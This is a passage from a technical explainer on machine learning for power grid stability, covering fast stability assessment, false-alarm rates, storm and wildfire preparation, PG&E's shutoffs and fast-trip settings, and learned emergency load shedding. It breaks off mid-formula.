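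Combinations of losses take far longer to analyze. At 3.9 seconds each, the 184,528 pairs of line losses on the Bonneville network would take more than eight days on one machine. More processors would shorten this, but more detailed models take longer to run. A presentation published by ESIG, an industry group for grid engineers, describes a tool that models wind and solar plants in great detail and starts a new cycle only every 30 to 60 minutes. Powertech's *DSA Manager Real-Time Grid Security Monitoring* describes a commercial product that starts a cycle whenever a new snapshot of the grid arrives.

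Operators rely on limits that engineers work out in advance. According to AEMO's *Limits advice guidelines*, the Australian market operator builds voltage and stability limits into its market software as constraint equations, so that it dispatches power plants within those limits. In Korea, engineers prepare a rule-based remedial action for each outage on a list, because the control system doesn't have time to simulate every outage.

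Song and colleagues reduce each simulation to one number, the transient stability index:

η = (360° − δmax) / (360° + δmax)

Here δmax is the largest angle between any two generators during the simulation. If δmax is 120°, η is 0.5 and the case counts as stable. If δmax is 480°, η is about −0.14, and one generator has slipped more than a full electrical cycle ahead of another. A learned model is trained to predict the sign of η without running the simulation.

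### From measurements to a warning

The model is trained offline on simulated faults labelled stable or unstable, and then needs only the current conditions as input in the control room. Song and colleagues' model produces a result in 4.3 milliseconds, about 900 times faster than the simulation. At that speed, checking all the Bonneville pairs would take 13 minutes, but this would first require training models that are valid for every pair.

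The timing of the input data determines whether operators or automatic controls can use the warning. *Revisiting data-driven dynamic security assessment with a tabular foundation model* (Arowolo, Yang and Cremer, 2026) distinguishes two approaches. Pre-fault assessment uses steady-state data to predict whether the grid would become unstable if a particular fault happened. It runs minutes to hours ahead, so operators have time to change the output of power plants. Post-fault assessment uses phasor measurements from around the time of the fault to detect whether the grid is becoming unstable and activate automatic emergency controls.

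Few utilities can afford a phasor measurement unit at every bus. In *Machine Learning-Based State Estimation for an Actual Transmission System*, Moshtagh, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) use neural networks to estimate the state of the whole grid from incomplete phasor coverage. They test the method on field data from a US utility, which is rare in this literature.

The next step is to choose the model's inputs, or features. Song and colleagues tried pairs from a list of ten candidates. The best pair on January data was the power flowing from the generating region to the main load centre and the voltage angle between the two. It gave 91.7% accuracy, while no other pair in that comparison reached 85%. This makes physical sense because generators cannot deliver their power during a short circuit, so they speed up and the angle widens. A grid that starts with a wide angle has less room left before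 90 degrees.

Other models represent the whole network as a graph, with buses as points and lines as connections with their own data, such as loading and reactance. *Graph Machine Learning* (2026) describes possible outputs: a stability label for the whole grid, a numerical stability margin, or the generators and areas most at risk. A margin is more useful to an operator than a label because it shows whether a change in generation is improving stability. Cascade models also predict which lines will trip.

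### How the models differ

Arowolo and colleagues compared trees, graph networks and other models on one task, and the table uses their timings for assessing one fault under 12,000 operating conditions. The timing for physics-informed networks comes from *Physics-Informed Graph Neural Jump ODEs for Cascading Failure Prediction in Power Grids* (Sevak, Jadhav and Bui, 2026).

| Model | How it produces an answer | Computing time | Data needed | If the network changes |
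|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Applies a series of yes-or-no tests to flows, voltages and angles | 0.003 s for 12,000 conditions | Hundreds to thousands of simulations per fault | Usually needs retraining |
| Recurrent network | Processes measurements in time order and updates an internal summary | Short, but data must first arrive from after the fault | A full time series for every simulated fault | The change enters only through its effect on the measurements |
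| Graph neural network | Passes information between buses along the lines | About 0.05 s for 12,000 conditions | Thousands of simulations, plus data on each line | Can take the new layout as input, but may still be wrong |
| Physics-informed network | Any network whose training penalises breaches of physical laws | About 0.005 s per cascade | Potentially fewer simulations, plus the equations | Depends on whether the inputs and equations include the change |

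All of these are fast enough for a control room, so speed is a poor reason to choose between them. A decision tree has the advantage that an operator can read its tests and compare them with experience.

The amount of simulation needed matters more, because engineers may have to repeat it whenever the grid changes. Arowolo and colleagues tested a tabular foundation model, a neural network trained once on 100 million synthetic datasets. It takes labelled examples as part of its input and needs no retraining. With 120 examples per fault, it averaged about 90% on a score that counts missed and false alarms and weights the stable and unstable classes equally, about 5 points better than boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees. Simulating 120 examples took about 24 seconds of processor time, compared with 40 minutes for the 12,000 that researchers typically use. With 12,000 examples,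 the foundation model still had the best score on that measure, but its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on stable and on unstable cases) was 97.7%, compared with 97.8% for the best competitor.

### What the tests found

Song and colleagues ran 207,360 simulations of a severe fault on Korea's 765-kilovolt network, using a year of real operating data. Their support vector machine, a model that draws a boundary between stable and unstable cases, averaged 93.5% accuracy. But stable cases outnumbered unstable ones by about eight to one, so labeling every case stable would have been about 89% accurate. In December the model's accuracy was 87.5%, which may be worse than labeling every case stable, depending on that month's mix of cases. Its recall ranged from 0.96 in August to 0.70 in December. If recall refers to unstable cases, as the eight-to-one ratio implies, the model missed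 30% of them in December. The researchers attribute the weak results in November and December to faulty data from the control system.

Arowolo and colleagues simulated 22 faults on a 68-bus test grid, each under 120,000 operating conditions. A single foundation model covering all 22 faults detected 90% of the unstable cases on average. However, the faults were unusually dangerous, with 44% of the simulated cases unstable. A fault that caused instability in only 1% of cases is more relevant to a real grid. For that fault, the model detected 59% of the unstable cases, missing about 49 of roughly 120 in a test set of 12,000. An earlier method for assessing many faults at once detected just 3%, because it classified almost every case as stable. Covering all 22 faults also made the foundation model slower, but it still took only about 6 milliseconds per case, compared with 0.2 seconds for a simulation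 on this small grid.

Sevak and colleagues' model predicts the cascade itself. It uses the state of the grid after the first outage to estimate which lines will trip, which buses will lose supply and how much demand will go unserved. The model first passes information between neighbouring buses, then adjusts for the gradual redistribution of power and the abrupt effect of each trip. Training penalises internal estimates in which the power flowing into a bus does not match the power flowing out. The researchers simulated 20,000 scenarios on each of two grids, one with 24 buses and one with 118.

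On the larger grid, the model scored 0.991 out of 1 for identifying the lines that tripped, on a measure that rewards catching failures without raising false alarms. It scored 0.960 without the physics penalty, and a plain network with no information about the grid's layout still scored 0.946. These scores are for predicting the final outcome in one step. When the model predicted the cascade round by round, using its own predictions as the next input, its score fell to 0.887 and the share of variation in lost demand it explained fell from 95% to 73%. No cascade in the 118-bus data lasted more than two rounds, so errors could build up much further in a longer one. An operator could reasonably use the one-step prediction to decide which outages to simulate in full, but the predicted sequence is a weaker basis for choosing which line to protect next.

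### Oscillations and voltage collapse

An operator who faces an oscillation needs to know whether it is dying away and where it comes from. In Denmark, phasor measurement units at 19 locations recorded an oscillation of 0.15 Hz. *Data-Driven Post-Event Analysis with Real-World Oscillation Data from Denmark* (2025) fits a mathematical model to two minutes of these recordings and calculates how much each location contributed. The method ranked location 19 first, and Energinet, the Danish grid operator, had also traced the oscillation to that location, where a plant connected through power electronics had badly set controls. The method succeeded on field data, but only on a single event, analyzed afterwards. With the same result during the event, operators would have known which plant to call.

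A recommended action can damp an oscillation and still harm the grid. *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026) reports that reconnecting lines in Spain improved damping. A monitor that tracked only damping would therefore have shown the grid becoming safer while its voltage rose.

*At the edge of Donsker's Theorem* (2025), a statistics paper, scans for abrupt changes in an hour of frequency measurements taken in Freiburg, Germany, around the time of the same blackout. The scan flagged the blackout and several intervals before it, one of them about five minutes earlier. The paper suggests that such signals could serve as an early warning. However, a single hour containing a blackout cannot show how often the scan would raise an alarm on an ordinary day, and an anomaly in German frequency would not have indicated that voltage was about to rise in Spain.

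Some methods for detecting voltage collapse in the seconds after a fault need no training. *Lyapunov Exponents in Power Systems* (2026), a survey, describes monitors that calculate whether changes in voltage are growing or shrinking. If the size of the change between successive readings halves over one second, the Lyapunov exponent is ln(0.5) = −0.69 per second, and the voltage is settling. If it doubles, the exponent is +0.69 per second, and the voltage is becoming unstable. A voltage that swings while it recovers can briefly look unstable, so one version of the method follows the average trend instead of the raw readings. Researchers have tested the full monitoring system, including a physical phasor measurement unit, on a simulated 9-bus grid. Later versions allow for communication delays and generate alarms.

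These models might not have caught the Iberian cascade, because a model can only learn to predict the kind of failure that its labels describe. The transient stability index measures only the angles between generators. Albustami and Taha point out that the usual calculation of how much more load a grid can carry before its voltage collapses ignores the voltage at plants' protection relays.

### How many alarms are real

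Suppose one snapshot of the grid in 1,000 is unstable, and a model classifies 99% of both stable and unstable snapshots correctly. Out of 100,000 snapshots, 100 are unstable and the model flags 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 stable ones, which adds 999 false alarms. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or 9%, are real.

In general, if p is the share of unstable snapshots, s the share of those that the model catches, and f the share of stable snapshots that it wrongly flags, then

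share of alarms that are real = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f)

The table keeps s at 99% and f at 1%, and changes only how common instability is.

| Unstable snapshots | Accuracy of always answering "stable" | Share of the model's alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 90% | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.99% | 1% |

For a person who reads the alarms, 9% may be good enough. With one snapshot every five minutes, the model raises about three alarms a day, and a full simulation can check each one in seconds. This reduces the number of simulations from 100,000 to 1,098 but misses one case. Checking more faults produces more alarms, however. If the same rates apply to each of 500 faults, the model raises about 1,600 alarms a day, so the software should run the simulations itself and show the operator only the cases they confirm. Cassiadoro and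 colleagues note that high false-alarm rates erode operators' trust, and that a major disturbance can already set off hundreds or thousands of alarms.

False alarms do much more harm when they trigger automatic action. In the earlier three-line example, cutting 40 MW to avoid a possible loss of 240 MW was worthwhile only if the chance of collapse exceeded one in six, or about 17%, and these alarms are right only 9% of the time. Acting on all 1,098 of them would disconnect 43,920 MW to prevent losses of 23,760 MW. To break even, the model would have to halve its false-alarm rate to about 0.5%. Waiting for two alarms in a row would help less than it seems, because consecutive snapshots are so similar that the model is likely to repeat its mistake.

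A better solution is to run the model only after a severe fault. If one such fault in ten leads to instability, 92% of the same model's alarms are then correct. A pre-fault alarm can still arm a remedial action scheme, and a false alarm then doesn't affect customers as long as the fault doesn't happen.

### What the training data leave out

Real cascades are too rare to train on. Nineteen years of Bonneville records contain only about 240 groups of three or more lines lost within a minute, most of them harmless to customers, and the grid itself changed over that time. Cassiadoro and colleagues add that companies treat much of their data as proprietary, and that realistic data on adverse conditions are scarce, especially on remedial action schemes. (Models that predict outages from weather forecasts have more events to learn from, but they answer a different question.)

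Researchers rely on simulators, so an accuracy of 98% means the model agrees with the simulator 98% of the time. Arowolo and colleagues assume that relays clear every fault in exactly 0.1 seconds. They also assume that customers' demand falls automatically when voltage falls, which makes a grid easier to stabilise. Sevak and colleagues leave operators' actions, remedial action schemes and hidden faults in protection systems out of their simulations.

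The choice of cases can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Song and colleagues excluded cases in which the simulation failed to converge, and so does *Causal–Structural Dynamic Graph Learning for Online Transient Stability Trajectory Prediction* (2026). Some of these failures are numerical accidents, but others may be the most stressed conditions. The second study kept 995 scenarios on a 39-bus grid and tested on 100 of them. Even if a model makes no errors on 100 cases, its true error rate could still be about 3%, which is far too high for an alarm meant to find one unstable snapshot in 1,000.

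Missing measurements are a routine problem. *A Graph Neural Network with Auxiliary Task Learning* (2025) cites typical losses of 10% to 30% of phasor data in operation, and trains a graph network to fill the gaps from the remaining sensors. Its simulated voltages all lie within 5% of normal. On Spain's 400-kilovolt grid, 435 kV is almost 9% above normal, so training data limited to this range would have excluded the voltages that mattered most. Deliberately falsified readings are harder to handle than missing ones because they don't show up as gaps.

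The grid's layout changes whenever a line or power plant goes in or out of service. When Song and colleagues trained one model on three months of data instead of one month, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 84.7%, so they use a separate model for each month. Arowolo and colleagues removed all faults at one bus from the training data, then tested the foundation model on those faults, with ten new examples to help it adapt. It detected 78% of the unstable cases, compared with 84% when the training data included other faults at the same bus. The evidence is mixed for graph networks, which should in principle handle such changes better. *Graph Machine Learning* cites one that diagnosed faults accurately on a 123-bus grid after layout changes that were absent from its training data. In Arowolo and colleagues' test, however, a graph network did worse on unseen faults than the foundation model, which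 was given the electrical distance from each fault to eight reference buses.

### What grid operators use

Cassiadoro and colleagues concluded in 2021 that most machine learning methods proposed for power grids had never reached real-world use. More recent documents from operators show progress mainly in forecasting. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two machine learning tools that the Texas grid operator uses to forecast the charge of batteries and the demand of large flexible customers. It lists finding the source of oscillations only as a potential use. The obstacles it names are that much of the data is incomplete, inconsistent or hard to access, and that few staff have experience with machine learning. Arowolo and colleagues say that operators currently prefer one classifier for each fault, but they do not name a control room that runs such a system.

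The closest example in service is much simpler. Tasmania and South Australia can run with very little inertia, which increases the reserves they need to keep frequency stable. Calculating the exact requirement is complex and iterative. According to AEMO's *Limits advice*, the operator replaced that calculation with a multiple regression, a formula fitted to data, that accounts for inertia and demand. The operator uses it to set aside reserves before anything goes wrong, not to raise alarms, so a small error leaves slightly too much or too little reserve rather than needlessly cutting power to some customers.

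## Preparing the grid hours before a storm or wildfire

Forecasters can usually predict a storm or a dry, windy day well in advance, which gives operators time to start extra power plants, reduce transfers over exposed lines, postpone maintenance, move repair crews closer, or switch off lines that might start a fire. Each precaution costs money or leaves customers without power, and the forecast may be wrong. Damage models estimate what is likely to break, so that operators can judge which precautions are worth taking. Accuracy matters more than speed at this stage because people have time to check every step.

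### From a wind forecast to a set of outages

A fragility curve gives the probability that a component fails at a given wind speed. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Spatially Dependent Sampling of Component Failures for Power System Preventive Control*, use a common form:

P = Φ((ln w − ln w₀) / β)

Here w is the wind speed, w₀ is the speed at which the component has a 50% chance of failing, and β describes how gradually the risk rises around that speed. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the result to a probability. For a line with w₀ = 60 metres per second and β = 0.2, the chance of failure is 33% at 55 m/s and 18% at 50 m/s, so a forecast that is 5 m/s too low nearly halves the predicted risk. Such errors are a concern with AI weather models, which learn from past weather instead of solving the equations of the atmosphere. *Forecast lead time and the timing of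 crew deployment* (Golkar, Alves de Oliveira and Alipour, 2026) cites evidence that these models capture the overall structure of storms but underestimate peak winds.

To build an outage scenario, a program draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each line and counts the line as lost if the number is below the line's failure probability. Repeating this thousands of times produces a set of scenarios, some with no losses and a few with many. Most studies draw each line's outcome independently. But if a hurricane is stronger or passes closer than forecast, it endangers all the lines in its path at once.

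Suppose a hurricane is equally likely to pass near a city or well away from it. Each line into the city has a 38% chance of failing in the first case and 2% in the second, or 20% overall. A program that treats two lines as independent would calculate a 4% chance of both failing, but the true figure is 7.2% because the hurricane's track affects both. With eight lines, the program would put the chance of losing all of them at about 1 in 390,000, when it is actually about 1 in 4,600. Hurricane Ida brought down all eight transmission lines into New Orleans in 2021, as *Scheduling Electricity Production Units to Mitigate Severe Weather Impact* (2026) recounts.

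Li and colleagues derive these shared risks from a model of the hurricane's wind field. They calculate how much an error in each hurricane parameter would change the wind at every line. Two lines are likely to fail together if both are sensitive to the same parameter and the forecast of that parameter is uncertain. In tests with pairs of components, with 3,000 scenarios per setting, the correlation between winds mattered most, and average wind strength made little difference.

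### From outages to an operating decision

Suppose two of these lines supply the city and either can carry all its demand, so only the loss of both causes a blackout. Starting a local 100 MW power plant beforehand costs $250,000 and would keep 100 MW of demand supplied during a ten-hour repair. If each megawatt-hour of lost supply costs customers $5,000, the plant saves $5 million when both lines fail. If the lines fail independently, the chance of losing both is 4%, so the expected saving is $200,000, which is less than the cost of starting the plant. With the shared track, the expected saving rises to $362,000, and the plant is worth starting.

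On a real grid, an optimisation program makes this comparison for all the power plants together. Engineers call this unit commitment because it decides which generating units will run. A stochastic version minimises the average cost over all scenarios. A robust version, such as the one in *Scheduling Electricity Production Units to Mitigate Severe Weather Impact*, prepares for the worst case in a chosen range, however unlikely. In the example, a robust program would start the plant under either assumption if its range included the loss of both lines and the saving in that case exceeded the cost.

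Li and colleagues tested the stochastic approach on a synthetic Texas grid during a simulated Hurricane Harvey. Correlated sampling produced severe scenarios that independent sampling missed, and schedules that ignored the correlation were less robust against them. However, if the lines survive, the extra plants scheduled for severe scenarios may produce more than the grid needs. All the evidence comes from simulation, and it depends on the fragility curves describing the real equipment correctly. The method itself uses statistics and optimisation, so machine learning would contribute mainly through the weather forecast.

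### When to send for repair crews

Utilities borrow each other's repair crews before large storms, which can cost tens of millions of dollars a day. A utility that asks early gets more crews but must place them using a less accurate forecast. Golkar and colleagues studied this tradeoff using forecasts issued 24 to 120 hours ahead by two AI weather models, GraphCast and FourCastNet. They combined the forecasts with outage records from 2,491 US counties and trained boosted decision trees to predict where outages affecting at least 5% of homes would last a day or more. They trained the model on data from 2022, tuned it on data from 2023 and tested it on data from 2024.

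The researchers then placed hypothetical crews in the counties with the highest predicted risk and measured what share of the outages occurred there. Forecasts made five days ahead did significantly worse than those made three days ahead. One-day forecasts did significantly better than three-day forecasts only for outages that had not yet started. Requesting all the crews early also worked better than getting fewer of them late. To decide when to request crews, utilities can use a break-even share, which is the share of crews they would need to get late to do as well as requesting all of them early. If that share is 90%, a utility that expects to get only 80% of its crews by waiting until the last day should request them three days ahead.

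The study's measure adds up the share of homes without power in each county, so an outage affecting 90% of homes in a small rural county counts as much as one affecting 90% of homes in Houston's county. A utility deciding where to send crews would also weigh the number of customers. The most severe outages in the test year fell in only 18 storm weeks, so the differences between lead times are quite uncertain.

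The study also found two problems that buyers of such models should know about. First, soil and rainfall data appeared to improve predictions greatly, but the usual way of preparing these data includes rain that falls after the forecast is issued, which inflated their apparent skill by 42% to 53%. After correction, the data still made the model 17.5% more skilful a day ahead but did not significantly improve crew placement. Second, the model's uncertainty ranges were unreliable for tropical cyclones, the storms that mattered most. The ranges should have contained the true severity in 90% of cases but did so in only 48%. The researchers had calibrated them on data from 2023, and 2024 brought more destructive hurricanes, including Helene and Milton.

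Some utilities already use outage forecasts this way. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which serves much of northern and central California, uses a storm outage model to decide where to station staff for repairs and patrols, according to a monitoring report published by the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC, 2025).

### What operators did in Winter Storm Fern

Winter Storm Fern brought extreme cold, snow and freezing rain to the eastern two-thirds of the United States from 23 to 27 January 2026. Ice brought down trees and local power lines, and about a million people lost power, mostly in the Southeast. The transmission grid held, and operators did not have to shed any load. In *Testimony of James B. Robb* (2026), NERC's chief executive told Congress that operators had cancelled or recalled non-critical maintenance, reduced transfers, increased reserves, conserved fuel and asked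 customers to use less electricity. Between 24 January and 3 February, operators declared 26 energy emergency alerts, two of them at the highest level. The US Department of Energy also issued 20 emergency orders, and grid operators reported that the power plants covered by the orders made a material contribution.

Robb lists no AI tool among these measures. Machine learning may still have contributed through demand forecasts, such as those ERCOT uses in Texas, but people made the decisions using established procedures. Robb also credits years of work to prepare power plants for winter, and a natural gas system that performed much better than in earlier storms. The storm was less cold than forecast, and closed schools and businesses lowered demand, so Fern is a weak test of how well the same measures would work in a longer or colder storm.

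### Half an hour's warning of a solar storm

Solar storms give operators much less time. They disturb the Earth's magnetic field, which drives currents through long transmission lines. These currents can saturate transformers, which absorb more reactive power and can make voltage unstable, as *Machine learning applications in the heliosphere* (2026) explains. Microsoft Research's *Forecasting space weather risks on power grids* (2026) presents a machine learning system that predicts, 30 to 60 minutes before a storm arrives, where damage is likely. An earlier AI model, described by NASA, uses spacecraft measurements of the solar wind to give 30 minutes' warning.

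Distance limits how early such warnings can come. The spacecraft that measure the incoming solar wind are about 1.5 million km from Earth, and a wind of 400 to 800 km per second covers that distance in roughly 30 to 60 minutes. Earlier warnings would have to come from observations of the Sun, which reveal less about how the storm will affect a particular grid.

Britain operates a forecasting system called SAGE. Sidik reports in *U.K. Space Weather Prediction System Goes Operational* that, during a real storm, SAGE made two forecasts of the current in the grid 30 minutes ahead, and the value it later calculated in real time fell between them. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one storm, and the forecasts were compared with SAGE's own later estimate. According to *Machine learning applications in the heliosphere*, learned models that predict these currents directly from the solar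 wind work at specific sites with good measurements. Half an hour is enough time to reduce transfers or connect capacitors to support voltage, but usually not to bring a line back from maintenance.

### Planned shutoffs in California

Wildfires can damage the grid, and the grid can also start them. A single faulty hook on a PG&E transmission line started the 2018 Camp Fire, the deadliest in California's history, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Public Safety Power Shutoffs Under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* (2026). California's utilities now use two measures to prevent such fires. In a planned safety shutoff, staff switch off lines before dangerous weather arrives. Under fast-trip settings, protective devices disconnect a line automatically as soon as they detect a fault.

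PG&E's staff use models that estimate the weather, the chance of an outage and the potential for fire to help them decide on planned shutoffs. When the company updated its guidance in 2025, it applied the old and new versions to the 15 largest events from 2008 to 2024. Following the new version would have cut off more customers in nine events and fewer in six, about 3% more overall. State rules require PG&E to notify affected customers in stages, starting two to three days before a shutoff.

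PG&E carried out four planned shutoffs in 2025. Two in January each affected fewer than 600 customers, according to PG&E's *2025 Public Safety Power Shutoff Post-Season Report* (2026). In June, the company kept power on for 62,982 customers who would otherwise have lost it, mostly by dividing circuits into smaller sections. PG&E's *Annual Implementation Report for 2025 Wildfire Mitigation Plan* (2026) reports a 95% reduction in catastrophic wildfire risk from extreme weather. It also reports that 1,442 cases of damage or hazards, across 31 shutoffs in seven years, could have started a fire. Many of these might never have ignited anything, so the shutoffs may have prevented fewer than 1,442 fires.

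Switching off a transmission line can also weaken the rest of the grid. In the earlier three-line example, removing one line in advance would leave the other two 20% overloaded, just as a fault would. Before switching it off, operators would have to start a plant in the city or reduce the city's demand. The extra current can also raise the fire risk on the remaining lines. *Enhancing Operational Grid Resilience Against Wildfires Under Decision-Dependent Uncertainties* (2026) accounts for this on a 30-bus test grid by recalculating the ignition risk of the other lines whenever the program switches one off.

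Conventional optimisation takes a long time to find the best combination of lines to switch off on a large network. *Machine Learning Guided Optimal Transmission Switching to Mitigate Wildfire Ignition Risk* (2025) uses machine learning to speed up the search for a combination that leaves as little demand unserved as possible, and compares the result with a simple rule that switches off lines above a risk threshold. With days of notice, operators can treat such a tool's proposal as advice and check it with a full power-flow calculation before switching anything.

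### Fast-trip settings and the dispute over them

Fast-trip settings make protective devices more sensitive, so that they cut power within a tenth of a second when, for example, a branch touches a line. PG&E checks the fire risk once a day and arms the settings where it is high enough. The devices then follow a fixed rule, with no machine learning. This is the combination of slow calculation and fast rule suggested earlier for overvoltage. The settings cover 46,000 miles of local lines and about 2 million customers, according to the *PG&E Independent Safety Monitor Status Update Report* (2026) by Filsinger Energy Partners, a monitor working under a contract approved by the state regulator.

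| | Planned shutoff | Fast-trip setting |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what cuts the power | PG&E's staff, advised by models | A protective device |
| Trigger | Forecast of dangerous weather | A fault on the line |
| Notice to customers | Normally two to three days | None |
| PG&E's use in 2025 | Four events | 1,186 outages from January to July |
| PG&E's estimate of the benefit | 95% less catastrophic wildfire risk from extreme weather | 69% fewer ignitions in high fire-risk conditions |

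The 69% figure compares ignition rates through 2025 with those from 2018 to 2020 and adjusts for weather. It also includes the effect of a related system that detects fallen lines. For 2024, PG&E put the effect of the fast-trip settings alone at 65%. Ignitions have fallen. In 2025 PG&E recorded 57 reportable ignitions in high-threat areas, the fewest since its records began in 2015. But over the same period the company also buried lines, insulated others and cleared vegetation, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop the settings caused.

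The effect on customers is easier to measure. In the first seven months of 2025, the 1,186 outages affected 925,505 customers, counting repeat outages, for an average of 141 minutes. The same lines had 10 reportable ignitions. If the 69% estimate applied to this period, there would have been about 32 ignitions without the settings, so the settings prevented about 22, or one for roughly every 42,000 customer interruptions. The settings caused fewer interruptions than this ratio implies, because some of these faults would have cut power under normal settings too.

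Whether preventing ignitions is worth the outages depends mainly on how often an ignition becomes a disaster. Most stay small, but one like the Camp Fire can do more harm than years of outages. The monitor reports that fires linked to PG&E's equipment caused no deaths or injuries and destroyed no buildings in the past three years. However, an unannounced outage can endanger someone who depends on medical equipment at home, and a count of prevented ignitions doesn't include that harm.

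Regulators have raised this concern since the programme began. In October 2021 the president of the state utility commission ordered PG&E to report on the programme's performance, according to CPUC's *Protective Equipment and Device Settings (PEDS)*. In 2023 the commission held a workshop on reliability that included local governments and its own consumer advocates. The state's wildfire-safety office, Energy Safety (2024), approved PG&E's plan but told the company to make progress on evaluating how the settings affect safety. PG&E has since given batteries to some at-risk customers and shortened the average outage, but it still ranks in the worst quarter of US utilities for total time customers spend without power.

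The company is also testing even faster settings on ten circuits, for use only in extreme fire conditions. These reduce the energy released by a fault by up to 55%. The case for them rests partly on 20 ignitions in such conditions from 2022 to 2025, 11 of them on lines where the device's delay was longer than 60 milliseconds. This is weak evidence at best, because there are so few cases and we don't know how many devices used each delay.

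Better information can shorten the outages caused by fast-trip settings without making the settings slower to cut power. Normally, crews must patrol a line before switching it back on. In a 2025 pilot, crews could check updated weather data and skip the patrol if, for instance, rain had lowered the fire risk. Of the 11 outages in which this worked, two ended within five minutes and the other nine lasted 21 minutes on average. The average for all fast-trip outages that year was 137 minutes, according to Filsinger Energy Partners.

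PG&E also uses machine learning to find faulty equipment before it causes a fire. A model called IONA uses smart-meter readings and weather data to detect failing transformers, and engineers review the results. PG&E credits the wider smart-meter programme, which also includes a physics-based model, with preventing 13 ignitions in 2025. That figure depends on the company's judgement of what would have happened without the programme. The software's output is only advisory, so a false alarm leads to an inspection, not an outage.

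### How a fire can destabilise the wider grid

The Blue Cut fire began in the Cajon Pass in southern California on the morning of 16 August 2016 and quickly reached a major transmission corridor. That day it caused thirteen faults on 500-kilovolt lines and two on 287-kilovolt lines. One of these faults, at 11:45, caused solar plants over a wide area to cut their output by a total of 1,178 MW, according to NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017). Relays had cleared the fault correctly in about 0.04 seconds, and the fault itself had not disconnected any of the solar plants from the grid.

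About 700 MW of solar power tripped because the fault briefly distorted the voltage waveform, and the plants' inverters, which convert solar power to alternating current, incorrectly measured a very low frequency. They were set to disconnect within 10 milliseconds at 57 Hz or below. The western grid's actual frequency never fell below 59.867 Hz, and it reached that low only after the solar power was lost. Another 450 MW or so stopped because voltage had dipped below the inverters' limit, and took about two minutes to return to full output.

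The grid survived, and frequency recovered in about seven minutes. Manufacturers proposed a short delay before an inverter trips on low frequency, so that it would ignore a distortion lasting a few hundredths of a second. NERC also recommended that inverters start restoring their output within five seconds if they pause during a voltage dip, and neither change required AI.

Another fire, Canyon 2, caused a similar loss in October 2017, which NERC analyses in its *900 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2018). *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection*, from WECC, the reliability organisation for the western grid, describes four more disturbances in 2024. In the largest, a fault at a 500-kilovolt substation led to the loss of 1,046 MW of solar and wind power.

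When a fire approaches a transmission corridor, the outage scenarios should include solar plants that may stop producing during a fault, even if every line returns to service. A damage model that predicts only line failures would miss this risk. Operators who plan for it can hold more reserve or reduce solar output in advance. Such a reduction happened by accident on the day of the Blue Cut fire. After the 11:45 fault, three solar plants kept 400 MW off the grid until the next day, reportedly because the grid operator had ordered them to. Three more faults that afternoon caused further solar losses of 30 to 311 MW, and NERC notes that these might have been larger if the 400 MW had been back in service.

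## Learned control of emergency load shedding

Today's load-shedding relays disconnect customers in preset amounts at preset thresholds. Researchers have trained controllers to choose how much load to shed, where and when, to suit each emergency. In simulations, these controllers usually restore voltage or frequency better than the relays, often while disconnecting fewer customers. No learned controller is known to shed load on a live transmission grid.

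### Why a fixed step can cut too much

*AC Dynamics-aware Trajectory Optimization with Binary Enforcement for Adaptive UFLS Design* (2025) contrasts these fixed relays with adaptive schemes, which adjust how much load they shed based on how far or how fast frequency falls.

Suppose the earlier 25 GW system loses 1 GW of generation and only load shedding responds. With H = 4 s, frequency falls by 0.25 Hz per second and reaches 49.0 Hz after four seconds. The first relay stage then disconnects 7.5% of demand, or 1.875 GW. This is 0.875 GW more than necessary, so frequency starts to rise by about 0.22 Hz per second and generators must quickly reduce their output. The cut also raises voltage.

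An adaptive controller can estimate the deficit by rearranging the formula for the rate of change of frequency:

deficit = 2·H·S·|df/dt| / f₀ = 2 × 4 × 25 × 0.25 / 50 = 1 GW

The controller cuts 1 GW of load, and frequency stops falling. But its estimate depends on the value used for the inertia constant, H. If H is actually 2 s, frequency falls twice as fast, and a controller still set to 4 s cuts 2 GW, which is worse than the fixed step.

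| Scheme | True H | Load cut | Surplus afterwards | Frequency afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed first stage | 4 s | 1.875 GW | 0.875 GW | Rises 0.22 Hz per second |
| Adaptive, assumes H = 4 s | 4 s | 1 GW | None | Steady |
| Fixed first stage | 2 s | 1.875 GW | 0.875 GW | Rises 0.44 Hz per second |
| Adaptive, assumes H = 4 s | 2 s | 2 GW | 1 GW | Rises 0.5 Hz per second |

A learned controller doesn't need this formula because it learns which load cuts worked in simulated emergencies. But it can make the same mistake if the grid has less inertia than in any of the simulations.

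The right place to cut load also varies with the disturbance. *Machine-Learning Driven Load Shedding to Mitigate Instability Attacks in Power Grids* (2025) simulates two attacks on a 14-bus grid and responds to both by disconnecting the load at the same bus. The cut restored stability in one case and made the disturbance worse in the other.

### What the controller sees, does and is rewarded for

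Much of the early work comes from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory. *Adaptive Power System Emergency Control using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Huang et al., 2019) studies a voltage problem common in hot regions. A short circuit makes the voltage dip, which stalls air-conditioner motors. The stalled motors draw so much current that the voltage stays low for several seconds after relays have cleared the short circuit. Disconnecting some of the motors lets the voltage recover.

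The researchers used a 39-bus grid on which the controller could shed load at three buses. It observes eight voltages and the share of load still connected at each of the three buses. Because a single reading doesn't show whether voltage is recovering, the controller receives the last ten readings, which cover one second. Every 0.1 seconds it decides, for each bus, whether to disconnect 20% of the original load or nothing, which gives eight possible actions. After each action it receives this reward:

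r = −1000, if any monitored voltage is below 0.95 more than 4 s after the fault clears

r = 260·ΣΔVᵢ − 150·ΣΔPⱼ − 3·u, otherwise

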